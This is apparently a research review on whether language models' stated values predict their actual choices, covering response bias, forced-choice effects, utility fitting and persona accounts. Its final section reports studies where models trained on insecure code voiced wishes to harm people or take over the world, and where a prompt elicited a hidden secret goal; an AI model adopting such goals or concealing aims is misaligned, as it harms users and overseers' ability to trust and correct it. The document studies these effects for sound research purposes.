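To test whether a statement of values improves prediction, a forecaster sets aside some of an agent's conduct and predicts it from the agent's past behaviour and from how similar agents behave in the same situation. She then adds the statement and checks whether her errors shrink.

Suppose a statement correlates with conduct at 0.41, the group average correlates with conduct at 0.70, and the statement correlates with the group average at 0.55. If the statement predicted conduct only through its correlation with the group average, it would correlate with conduct at 0.55 × 0.70, or 0.385, which is only slightly below 0.41. The group average alone explains 49.0% of the variation in conduct, and adding the statement raises this to 49.1%.

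Blandfort and Pawar's models did about as badly. After controlling for other models' conduct, a model's plain statement about itself correlated with its conduct at 0.04 (interval −0.06 to 0.14). Statements made after seeing the exact questions did add some predictive power, with a correlation of 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20), but even this may reflect skill at reading the questions rather than self-knowledge.

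A statement also adds little to a prediction based on past behaviour. In the earlier example, where a person's acts correlate at 0.15 with each other and with her statement, the average of 20 past acts explains 11.7% of the variation in her next act. Adding the statement raises this only to 11.8%. The statement adds more when the earlier acts come from very different situations, because those acts predict the next one less well. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own results from other conditions, the models' predictions improved to 0.19. But a separate model that read the same results reached 0.28, so the useful information was in the results themselves.

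In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had 35 configurations of open models rate possible responses to 5,144 situations, choose between those responses, and write free-form answers. Only 17 configurations gave enough usable ratings and choices. In the median one, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. That is far better than a coin toss, but a coin toss may be too low a baseline. Some responses may simply have been better, in which case another model's ratings would have predicted the choices too.

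The values in a model's ratings and in its free answers had a median rank correlation of 0.43. But a model's ratings for a situation matched its free answer to that situation only slightly better than its free answer to a random situation from the same collection. The difference was 0.07 on a measure where a perfect match scores 1. This figure is tentative because the software that labelled the values found none in nearly half of the free answers.

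### Screening, averages and single acts

Suppose a statement passes this test and a between-agent correlation of 0.41 remains. That correlation would be quite useful to someone choosing which of a thousand agents to inspect. If both scores are normally distributed, inspecting the 200 agents with the lowest stated scores would find about 25 of the 50 worst-behaved agents. Inspecting 200 agents at random would find 10 of them on average.

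Averages are easier still to predict. The error in predicting one agent's conduct is about 0.91 of a standard deviation, but for the average of 100 agents it is about 0.09, provided the errors are independent. Funder and Ozer similarly argue that even a correlation of 0.05 can matter before long when events repeat, although it is of very little use for predicting a single event. With language models the errors may not be independent, because all sessions of one model share the same weights. If the model's statements are a poor guide to its conduct in one session, they will probably be a poor guide in the rest, and averaging won't reduce the error.

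A measure of stated values that has a correlation of 0.41 with conduct is a poor safeguard against a rare and harmful act. Suppose one agent in a hundred would steal from its employer, and these agents have the lowest scores on the measure of conduct. Rejecting the 10% of agents with the lowest scores on stated values would stop only about 42% of the thieves, and about 96% of the rejected agents would have been honest. These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve even at the extremes, where that assumption is least reliable, and that thieves answer the questionnaire as candidly as everyone else.

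## How much of the gap does the measurement produce?

Correcting a correlation for noise removes only the effect of errors that change from one measurement to the next. An error that repeats every time makes the scores look reliable. For example, a model that tends to tick "agree" whatever the statement will do so again next week, and a researcher may mistake its steady scores for steady values. Some of the gap between stated and enacted values may therefore come from the questionnaires and dilemmas rather than from the agents.

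### Agreeing with opposite statements

Psychologists guard against this by mixing forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. On a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed because agreeing raises the score, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreeing lowers it. A worrier should agree with the first and disagree with the second. If a respondent agrees with both, we learn more about how they use the scale than about how much they worry.

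Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this design to compare 56 models with 20,993 people on the same 300-item personality questionnaire. They describe each answer with the equation

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

Here *x*ᵢⱼ is respondent *i*'s answer to item *j*, *m* is the midpoint of the scale and *θ*ᵢ is the respondent's level of the trait. The keying, *k*ⱼ, is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The response bias, *b*ᵢ, shifts every answer in the same direction regardless of the item's content, and *ε*ᵢⱼ is random noise.

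In this example, answers are on a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3 and no noise. Nadia worries a lot and has no response bias. A model leans neither toward nor away from worry but tends to agree with statements.

| | Trait (*θ*) | Bias (*b*) | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 4 | 0 | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 | 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 |
| The model | 3 | 1 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 |

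If the questionnaire had only forward items, Nadia and the model would look equally neurotic. With both kinds of item, a researcher can separate trait from bias. Half the difference between the two answers gives the trait's distance from the midpoint, which is 1 for Nadia and 0 for the model. Half the sum of the answers, minus the midpoint, gives the bias, which is 0 for Nadia and 1 for the model.

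Forward and reverse items can also separate trait from bias across a whole group. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those who score high on forward items will score low on reverse items, so their averages on the two sets will correlate negatively. If they differ mainly in bias, the correlation will be positive. Bias accounts for (1 + *ρ*)/2 of the variation between respondents, where *ρ* is that correlation. For neuroticism, *ρ* was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits on the questionnaire, the share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models.

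Five of the models answered every item with the same number, but excluding them didn't make any of the correlations negative. Some models leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, so a general tendency to please can't explain the bias. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models strongly favoured "yes" on yes-or-no logic questions, while others strongly favoured "no".

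The 84% share compares how much models differ in bias with how much they differ in the trait, so even a small bias could produce a share this high if training had made the models nearly alike in personality. This matters because the models in the dilemma studies were very similar. But many of the models' biases were larger than a typical person's.

More capable models were modestly less biased. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 billion to 70 billion weights, larger ones had slightly less bias, but the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, were less biased than the open ones. They matched the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness and had roughly twice the median person's bias on openness and extraversion. Their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively, which implies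 that bias accounts for more than half of the variation between them, but ten models are too few to estimate the share. The 81–90% figure mostly describes smaller open models.

### Reliable scores and biased tasks

Meyer and colleagues also gave the models 24 scales and tasks from Frey's study of risk taking. Together with the five personality scales, this made 29 instruments, some with only forward items and some with equal numbers of forward and reverse-keyed items. The larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less reliable an instrument looked, with a correlation of −0.95 among models but only −0.41 among people. When nearly all the items were forward, the models' Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would usually consider good. When the items were balanced, it fell to about zero or below.

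This problem also affects measures of enacted values, because some of the instruments were choices between gambles. A person who likes risk should choose the risky gamble whether it is labelled A or B. Many models tended to favour one label, whichever gamble it was attached to. A researcher who always labelled the risky gamble B would therefore record a taste for risk in a model that just prefers B. Replacing a questionnaire with a task doesn't solve the problem unless the task also balances the labels across the gambles.

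The equation also shows how much bias could lower the correlation between statements and conduct. Suppose a questionnaire has only forward items and bias makes up 84% of the variation in models' scores. Only 16% comes from the trait, so even if the trait completely determined conduct, scores and conduct would correlate at only √0.16, or 0.40. With a bias share of 9%, as among people, the ceiling would be √0.91, or 0.95. (This assumes no noise and a bias that has nothing to do with conduct.)

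The ceiling applies to correlations between agents, not to the profile correlation of 0.32 that Huang and colleagues found for models. Centring already removes a constant bias from the questionnaire scores. A habit of picking the first option in the dilemmas wouldn't explain the low correlation either, provided that each value appeared equally often in each position. Such a habit would bring the rates at which a model chose the ten values closer together without changing their order. So the bias that Meyer and colleagues measured could account for much of a gap between models, but it accounts for almost none of the best-known gap within them.

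### Letting a model answer "it depends"

Most studies of the gap make a model choose between two values even if it has no general preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested what happens when 24 models are allowed to decline to choose. They used 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, drawn from the principles Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models. To measure stated values, they asked the models which value in each possible pair should take priority when the two conflict, wording each question five ways.

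The measure of enacted values used 3,000 dilemmas from a collection that Chiu and colleagues published in 2025. Each dilemma places the model in a hypothetical role, such as an AI system monitoring a clinical trial, and offers two actions, neither of which is carried out. Another language model had labelled the values that supported each action. When a model chose an action, the values supporting that action counted as beating the values supporting the other. An Elo rating, the method used to rank chess players, turned these wins and losses into a ranking of the model's values.

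Mahajan and colleagues then correlated the two rankings under three sets of rules. When the rules let a model decline to choose, it could answer that the options were equal or that it depends. The researchers left these answers out of the rankings.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Correlation between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
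| May decline | Must choose | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

The increase to 0.7 makes sense if many forced answers meant very little. Suppose a model consistently puts truthfulness above creativity but has no general preference between privacy and justice. If it must pick one of those two, its answer may depend on the wording, but it still counts as much towards the model's ranking as the firm preference for truthfulness. If the model may decline, only the firm preference counts, so the remaining answers give a better picture of priorities that also appear in its choices.

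In the dilemmas, declining had the opposite effect because some models declined nearly every time. Mahajan and colleagues excluded models that gave neutral answers more than 99% of the time, but a model just under that limit would have its 16 values ranked on about 30 choices. With so little data, the ranking is mostly chance. Two unrelated rankings of 16 values will correlate above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in 20. Chance should produce as many positive correlations as negative ones, so if the correlations really do tend to be negative, there must be another explanation. Perhaps a cautious model answers only unusual dilemmas, where a value it normally ranks low is obviously at stake.

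The near-zero correlations are therefore poor evidence that models act against their values. The most useful setup for a forecaster lets the model decline the abstract question but makes it choose in the dilemma, because an agent at work usually has to choose. It can sometimes ask its user first, but a system monitoring a trial will eventually either report a problem or not.

However, the rankings behind the 0.7 rest on at most about half of the comparisons, because between 48% and 100% of the models' answers to the abstract questions were neutral. A goal summary based on these answers would be more accurate partly because it would make fewer claims. For the neutral comparisons, it should describe the model as having no general priority, and a forecaster would need details of the situation to predict the choice.

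### Giving a model its own ranking

If models depart from their stated values because they don't consider those values when choosing, reminding them should help. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking in the system prompt, with a definition of every value. They instructed the model to find the highest-ranked value behind each action and choose the action whose value ranked higher.

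A few small models came slightly closer to their stated rankings, but many moved further away, and the Claude models consistently did worse. Mahajan and colleagues cite work by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which the same kind of prompt improved agreement by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Longer lists of values may be harder to apply.

The failure counts against the idea that models only need reminding, but the test has two weaknesses. The prompt imposed a strict order on values that the model had often declined to rank, so it did not accurately reflect the model's answers. The scoring could also penalise a model that followed the prompt perfectly. If truthfulness ranks first and creativity last, and both support the same action, a model following that ranking will choose the action, and the scoring will credit creativity with a win too. The ranking calculated from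 the model's choices could therefore differ from the one in the prompt.

### A questionnaire written for models

Questionnaires written for humans may also contain the wrong questions for models. Meyer and colleagues give the example "I like to go to parties", which makes little sense for a system without a body. If models have stable dispositions that these questionnaires don't measure, better questions should bring models' statements closer to their conduct.

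Contreras asked models 300 questions that test this, because they are about things assistants do, such as refusing harmless requests, adding disclaimers and giving in when a user objects. The models rated 240 statements from 1 to 5, such as "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer." The other 60 questions described a user's request and asked which of four replies the model would be most likely to give. Contreras then used factor analysis, which groups items that respondents answer in similar ways, and kept 100 of the statements in five groups: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

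Even so, the models' self-descriptions predicted little of their behaviour, as the average correlation of 0.09 showed. The 151 human raters' scores correlated at 0.51 on average with those of three language models that judged the same kinds of replies, so the raters weren't just guessing. Observers could see differences in behaviour that the models' own answers did not predict.

Verbosity was the partial exception. Models that described themselves as more verbose barely wrote more words (a correlation of 0.12), but they were somewhat more likely to offer further help at the end of a reply (0.35). This fits the verbosity questions, many of which are about caveats, introductions and offers to continue.

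Better questions may not have been enough, because the objection about response bias applies to this questionnaire. Contreras wrote about half of the statements in reverse, but the factor analysis undid the balance. In the scoring key, agreeing with any statement on guardedness, boldness or verbosity raises the score for that trait, while disagreeing with any statement on responsiveness or deference does the same. A model scores as more responsive if it denies treating instructions as a starting point, and also if it denies following them exactly, so a model that disagrees with everything would look highly responsive.

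Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may have inflated the reliability of the scales, which ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. Meyer and colleagues found similar reliability when models answered scales keyed in one direction. If bias were as strong here as in their study, the correlation could not exceed about 0.40, even with no noise in the human ratings. Correcting for both the bias and that noise would raise the average correlation from 0.09 to about 0.3, and the upper end of its interval from 0.18 to nearly 0.7. The true figure is probably lower, because Contreras tested mostly larger models, which should be less biased. Still, the study can't rule out a substantial link between models' traits and their conduct, hidden by how they answer rating scales.

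The form of the question matters a great deal. Contreras compared two kinds of self-report about the same behaviours, rated statements and multiple-choice scenarios, and found that they ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. At least one of them must therefore be a poor guide to conduct, and choosing between them requires evidence of what the models do.

### When models judge models

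Researchers often use language models to rate conduct because human raters are slow and expensive, but this could hide part of the gap between stated values and conduct. In Contreras's study, the models' self-descriptions of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with ratings by model judges but at only 0.18 with ratings by people. If Contreras had used only model judges, the questionnaire would have seemed to work fairly well for this trait.

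No judge rated models from its own company, so favouritism towards related models is unlikely to explain the agreement. The agreement also remained after accounting for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the replies. Contreras suggests that training may give models a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which would affect both how they describe themselves and how they rate others.

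The evidence for this is weak. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 was just significant (*p* = 0.04), but would not be after correcting for the five traits tested. An earlier version of the analysis seemed to support it more strongly, but Contreras found a scoring error, and the corrected result is only suggestive. There is better evidence that judges can misread a trait. Their ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with a reply's word count, compared with 0.44 for people, so they were measuring little except length.

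This caution also applies to Rakshit and colleagues, who used models to decide which values a piece of advice supported. Their model coders agreed reasonably well with people overall, but could still share errors with the models that gave the advice. Researchers need people to rate some of the same replies to check for these errors, because several model judges could agree by making the same mistake.

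### What remains, and what applies to people

No study has corrected for response bias, forced answers and unsuitable questions together, so we don't know how much of the gap would remain. The answer format is the best-supported explanation for a gap within models. In one model, changing it raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.2 to 0.7, which increases the variation they share from 4% to 49%, but this is probably among the more striking cases. Response bias matters most when researchers compare models with one another. Using questions written for humans seems to matter less, because self-descriptions were still almost useless for predicting conduct after those questions were replaced. A balanced version of the new questionnaire could change that conclusion.

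Models still differ in lasting ways after bias in how they use a rating scale is removed. *Machine individuality* (2026), by Kriegmair and Wulff, separated three influences on how models rated words for qualities such as morality and emotional tone: what the models agree on, each model's general lean towards high or low ratings, and its particular reactions to particular words. Those reactions accounted for between 4.8% and 34% of the variation, depending on the quality. The study did not establish whether these differences predict anything a model does beyond rating words.

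People have response biases as well. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Krosnick's 1999 estimate that the human tendency to agree with any statement has an effect of around 10%. Reverse-keyed items help to detect this tendency, but people may misread negated statements. Many human questionnaires and tasks have no reversed items, and Meyer and colleagues suggest that some of these look more reliable than they are. But because bias explains so much less of the variation between people, it can't account for most of the weak correlations between people's attitudes and behaviour.

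Researchers may have underestimated the problem of forced answers in studies of people. Huang's human participants also had to choose in every dilemma, even without a clear preference, and they often changed their answer when a dilemma was repeated. Some of their inconsistency may have come from dilemmas where they would have preferred to answer "it depends". Asking them how strongly they preferred each choice would show whether their firm choices matched their stated values better than their reluctant ones.

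## Do a model's preferences stay the same when the task around them changes?

A researcher can base a goal summary on a model's choices rather than on what it says about its values. If the choices follow a steady pattern, the researcher can describe that pattern and use it to predict further choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest evidence that this works, and argue that large models have coherent value systems. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a coffee mug or $5,000, and turned the choices into a numerical ranking called a utility.

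### From choices to utilities

In each question, Mazeika and colleagues described two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only a one-letter answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten in each order, so that a tendency to answer "A" would cancel out.

They then looked for numbers that would reproduce the results. They assumed that each outcome *x* has a utility that varies from one choice to the next, with an average of *μ*(*x*) and a spread of *σ*(*x*), and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability that it chooses *x* over *y* is then

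*P* = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

Here Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a probability. A distance of 0 gives 50%, and 1 gives 84%.

In this invented example, the square root equals 1 for every pair. A model chooses $5,000 over a mug in 16 of 20 trials (80%), which puts the money's utility 0.84 above the mug's. It chooses the discovery of a new particle over $5,000 in 14 of 20 trials (70%), which puts the discovery 0.52 above the money. If the mug has a utility of 0, the money has 0.84 and the discovery 1.36. The model should therefore choose the discovery over the mug about 91% of the time, even though it has not been asked to compare them. If it usually chose the mug instead, its preferences would form a cycle, and no three utilities could fit all its choices.

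Mazeika and colleagues fitted each model's utilities to about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, then tested them on other pairs. GPT-4o's utilities correctly predicted its preferred outcome 92.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Among the 23 models, this accuracy rose with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Preference cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) also became rarer, and appeared in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes for the largest models.

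The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini also stayed much the same when the researchers translated the question into six other languages, rephrased it, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the question after a long software task.

A utility function fitted to a small share of the pairs can therefore predict the model's choices in most of the rest, as a good summary of its goals should. However, the test pairs combined outcomes that had already appeared in other pairs, and the model answered the same kind of question throughout. Larger models also had more similar utilities, so another large model's utilities might have predicted many of GPT-4o's choices too.

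Mazeika and colleagues ranked outcomes and also calculated exchange rates between them. They asked about different quantities of a good, such as lives saved in one country, and fitted a curve in which utility rises with the logarithm of the quantity. They then used the curves to calculate how much of one good had the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. An exchange rate is a much more precise claim than a ranking, so it is easier to overturn. These rates also come entirely from hypothetical choices, so they do not show whether models work for the outcomes they prefer.

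### The same choices in five writing tasks

People rarely use a model to answer bare A-or-B questions. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether models make the same choices when the question is part of an ordinary writing task. In four versions of the prompt, they added one line before the options telling the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and one line after them telling it to reason with that task in mind. In a fifth version, they asked the question with no task. The model could write several hundred words of reasoning before it chose.

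Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which was more democratic or had the more interesting culture. For each model and trait, the researchers compared the preferences from each pair of the five versions of the task, making 300 comparisons. The preferences differed significantly in 37% of them, whereas chance would produce about 5%.

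They repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B with the questions reworded or the temperature changed. Rewording made a significant difference in 10% of comparisons, temperature in 5%, and the writing task in 37%. *Utility Engineering* found that its utilities stayed stable when questions were reworded, but this offers limited reassurance that they would stay stable when the task changes.

The differences also followed the same pattern in all five models, which ranked Global South countries relatively higher in video scripts and Global North countries relatively higher when no task was given. Random noise is unlikely to produce the same pattern in models from American, French and Chinese companies.

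The other experiment used 50 outcomes in six categories: human life, money, animals, the powers of AI systems, world events, and the model's own survival or modification. The models compared every pair of outcomes 20 times in each version, and the researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each version.

| Comparison between versions of the task | Result |
|---|---|
| Average correlation between a model's rankings in two versions | 0.96 |
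| Average change in an outcome's rank, out of 50 | 2.5 places |
| Rank comparisons that differed significantly | 21.9% |
| Outcomes that changed rank significantly between at least two versions | 60.8% |
| Largest exchange rate divided by the smallest, for the median pair of outcomes | 2.47 |

The correlation of 0.96 and the 60.8% figure describe the same rankings and are compatible. Models broadly put saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above owing it, whatever they were writing. Because these outcomes are so far apart in the ranking, the overall correlation will be high even if close neighbours change places. The 60.8% counts an outcome as changed if it moved significantly between any two of the five versions, which is a much easier condition to meet than moving between two particular versions.

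Most of the changes in rank were within categories. The human life category consisted of averting one death or adding one year of life in each of seven world regions. Qwen's rankings of these outcomes correlated at 0.80 on average between versions, and at only 0.42 for the two versions that differed most. World events, such as nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease, changed rank by only 1.4 places on average.

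Some of these changes in rank may not matter much, because a tiny shift in utility can reverse the order of two regions if the model values preventing a death in each almost equally. Others would matter to anyone relying on the summary. In school essays, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions in video scripts and for none in the other three versions.

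### How far the exchange rates moved

Trhlik and colleagues gave "no change" a utility of zero and calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's. Suppose that with no task, averting a death has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1. The exchange rate is then 2. If their utilities are 3 and 0.6 in a Reddit post, the rate rises to 5, which is 2.5 times as large. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five rates was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models.

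This factor exaggerates the effect of changing the task once, because it compares the largest of five noisy estimates with the smallest, and those would differ even if nothing had changed. The typical factor between two versions was 1.55. Exchange rates also become unstable when the outcome in the denominator has a utility near zero, which helps explain why the factor reached about 22 for one pair in ten. With only $1 million or $100 million as the denominator, the exchange rate for human life still varied by a factor of about 1.9.

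We also can't infer from 2.47 how much the number of lives in a trade would change. Dividing the utilities of two single outcomes gives the number of lives only if saving ten lives has ten times the utility of saving one, and the logarithmic curves in *Utility Engineering* imply that it doesn't. The experiment is good evidence that relative utilities depend on the task, but it doesn't directly measure how a trade of ten American lives for one Japanese life would change.

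Capable models may be more coherent within one task without being more consistent across tasks. Claude had the largest share of significant changes in rank between tasks (33%), and Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest (12%). Yet outcomes moved nearly the same distance in both models' rankings, an average of 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. One likely reason Claude had more significant changes is that its choices were less noisy, which makes a shift of the same size easier to detect. Claude's exchange rates did vary more, by a median factor of 3.68 compared with 1.69 for Llama.

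Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether the models' preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted. A model might pick an option because it would suit a Reddit post, even if the model doesn't prefer it. Either way, a forecaster has to allow for the task. Removing the task doesn't solve the problem. Without one, the models reasoned in a formal, hedged style of their own, and their rankings were more unusual than in any version except the Reddit post. Utilities fitted to bare questions may therefore describe how a model answers bare questions rather than what it prefers in general.

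### Looking for cycles in small steps

Mazeika and colleagues searched for cycles in models' preferences among outcomes picked at random, which are often so different that a cycle is unlikely. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, gave models a harder test by changing one outcome a little at a time. Suppose a model prefers A to B, and A+ has more of whatever makes A good. The model should prefer A+ to both A and B. If it prefers A+ to A but B to A+, its preferences form a cycle.

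For *Incoherent Values?*, researchers at MINT Lab took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each. In one such "value ladder", shown in the paper's web version, a person spends ten minutes feeling a faint flicker of contentment at the lowest step, being happy at the middle step, and feeling happier than ever before at the highest. The researchers kept only ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, could put in the right order.

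When models compared steps of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. They also compared each step with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. As the happiness becomes more intense, a model should choose it over saving the alligator at least as often. GLM-4.5 Hybrid instead chose it less often at the fourth step than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth. Averaged over 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the pairings of a ladder with an alternative showed no such drop. Individual configurations ranged from 10.1% to 80.1%.

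This test is demanding because one small fall among six steps fails the whole series. If falls occurred independently, falls at about one step in twelve would produce a score of 59.5%. Many of the failures may not be cycles. A model that chooses the fourth step over the alligator 95% of the time and the fifth step 90% of the time still prefers both to the alligator. A cycle occurs only if the rate falls from above 50% to below it, so at most 40.5% of the series contain one, and the true share is probably lower. But Ajayi and colleagues report that choices were usually close to unanimous, so some of the falls must have been large.

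The test can also be too lenient. A model that always saves the alligator passes because its rate stays at zero, even though it doesn't respond to the person's happiness. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the highest score, but whose choices showed a significant trend up the ladder in only 58% of series, the lowest share of any configuration.

Ajayi and colleagues found no clear rise in coherence with capability, contrary to *Utility Engineering*. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41.3% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54.1%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and weaker model, scored 60.0%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5 Hybrid's from 79.5% to 70.7%. Reasoning also made significant trends less common in the GPT-5.4 models, so some of their improvement may have come from series that became flat.

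Even with this many falls, knowing that an outcome has improved helps to predict a model's choice, though less reliably when the improvement is small. Ajayi and colleagues fitted a formula to 80% of the comparisons and used it to predict the rest from the step and the alternative. Given one choice where the ladder option won and one where it lost, the formula gave that option a higher probability of winning in the choice it won about 92% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the steps, this dropped to 66%.

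### Longer answers and imagined lives

The values a model seems to hold can also change with the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2026) tested five small, older models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Qwen2 and OLMo families. For short answers, each model chose between two actions in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, and the researchers inferred from its choices which of 301 values it favoured. For long answers, it wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about each dilemma, starting with those for the values it preferred most, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared.

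Values inferred from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed more with each other than with answers with 5. Training the models as assistants generally improved agreement between short and long answers, but only modestly. The models were also more consistent on everyday dilemmas than on public controversies such as gun ownership and automation. Trhlik and colleagues similarly found greater instability on subjective questions.

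Nair and Wang changed more than the length of the answers, however. They scored multiple-choice answers by the action the model picked and essays by the order of the arguments, which may depend on what makes an essay flow. They also used GPT-4o to label the values each argument expressed, and labeling mistakes would lower the correlation between the two scores. OLMo's long answers agreed poorly with each other, so part of the mismatch between its short and long answers was noise. The study is a good reason not to assume that the values a model shows in multiple-choice answers carry over to its essays, but newer and larger models may be more consistent.

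In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) changed the model's imagined circumstances instead. They gave four models a 60-item personality questionnaire, first with no situation and then in 12 situations. Six were places, such as a bar or a workplace, and six were life events, such as marriage, divorce or losing a job. With no situation, scores barely changed over five repeats.

After an imagined divorce, GPT-4o mini's extraversion score fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism score rose by 11.6, on scales with a maximum of 60. Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness scores each fell by more than 12 points. The questionnaire presented these events as the models' own experiences, as in "You have recently experienced job loss". If a model answered the way a recently divorced person might, its scores would shift like this even if its usual conduct never changed. The study is therefore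 more like experiments that assign a persona than those that only change the task.

Yu and colleagues' figures don't support a comparison between models and people, though they conclude that life events change models' personalities far more. For divorce, their table gives a coefficient of 0.071 for Claude, close to the human figure of 0.051, but their text reports shifts of more than 12 points for the same model and event.

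The researchers also ran GPT-4o mini inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents. AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places, whereas GPT-4o mini by itself typically lost about 2. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the software and instructions around the model. A personality profile of GPT-4o mini would have been a poor guide to an agent built on it.

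### One system, one character or many stances?

The simplest interpretation is that a model has one set of values, measured with some noise. Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome a single average utility and treat the variation around it as random. If they are right, a new task should change a model's choices no more than a new wording does, and in no consistent direction, and the average over many tasks should be the best available summary of the model's values.

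The stable broad ranking and the success of utilities on untested pairs support this view. The task effects on Llama 3.3 70B count against it, because they were much more common than the effects of rewording. The shift in the same direction by all five models also counts against it. A weaker version could still be true, in which a model has one broad ranking and each task adjusts the details in a regular way. The summary should then include those adjustments, because a forecaster could use them.

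In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic offer a different account, which they present as a synthesis of earlier work by others. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters, much as a novelist does, while learning to continue human writing. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues think it makes sense to attribute goals and values to the Assistant, even if it is doubtful whether the underlying network has any.

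The persona account predicts that training a model to behave in a certain way will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who behaves that way. Its proponents cite experiments by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. This broad change did not appear when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code. The persona account explains the difference by what the code suggests about its author, who seems malicious if the code secretly endangers the user but obedient if the user requested it.

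These experiments are good evidence that a model's conduct in one task is connected to its conduct in others. If its values in each task were independent, training it on coding should not affect its opinions about humanity. Anthropic's researchers also report that models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for characters in their training text, and that strengthening a representation of sycophancy makes the Assistant more sycophantic.

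A persistent character can make different choices in different tasks, just as a journalist writes differently to her friends than in a news report, but the changes should make sense as the behaviour of one character. The PTCBench results fit this fairly well, since people might also answer more anxiously after a divorce. Claude's rankings of AI self-modification fit it less well. In a school essay, Claude ranked preventing self-modification above preventing most of the deaths, but in a news article it did not, and it is hard to see why one character would differ in this way.

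MINT Lab claims that the 10.1% score of GLM-4.5 Base, which had no training as an assistant, strongly supports the persona account. An untrained mixture of characters should be less coherent than a single character. However, the lab scored this model from the probabilities it gave to each answer, not from sampled answers. Probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so a series that would have stayed level in another model would probably fail here because of a tiny fall. The base model's series also fitted a rising pattern about as well as any other model's, at 0.964 where 1 is a perfect fit. The 10.1% score is therefore weak evidence that later training selected a more coherent character.

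A few words can also bring out a different character. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, and the text it generated next gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from discussions of dangerous AI. They think the model drew on familiar portrayals of AI to fill in what the phrase implied. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the Assistant a default character that a prompt can override. It also makes the account hard to refute, because almost any answer suits some character. Testing it would require a researcher to predict which character a prompt should produce and what that character would choose. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account explains.

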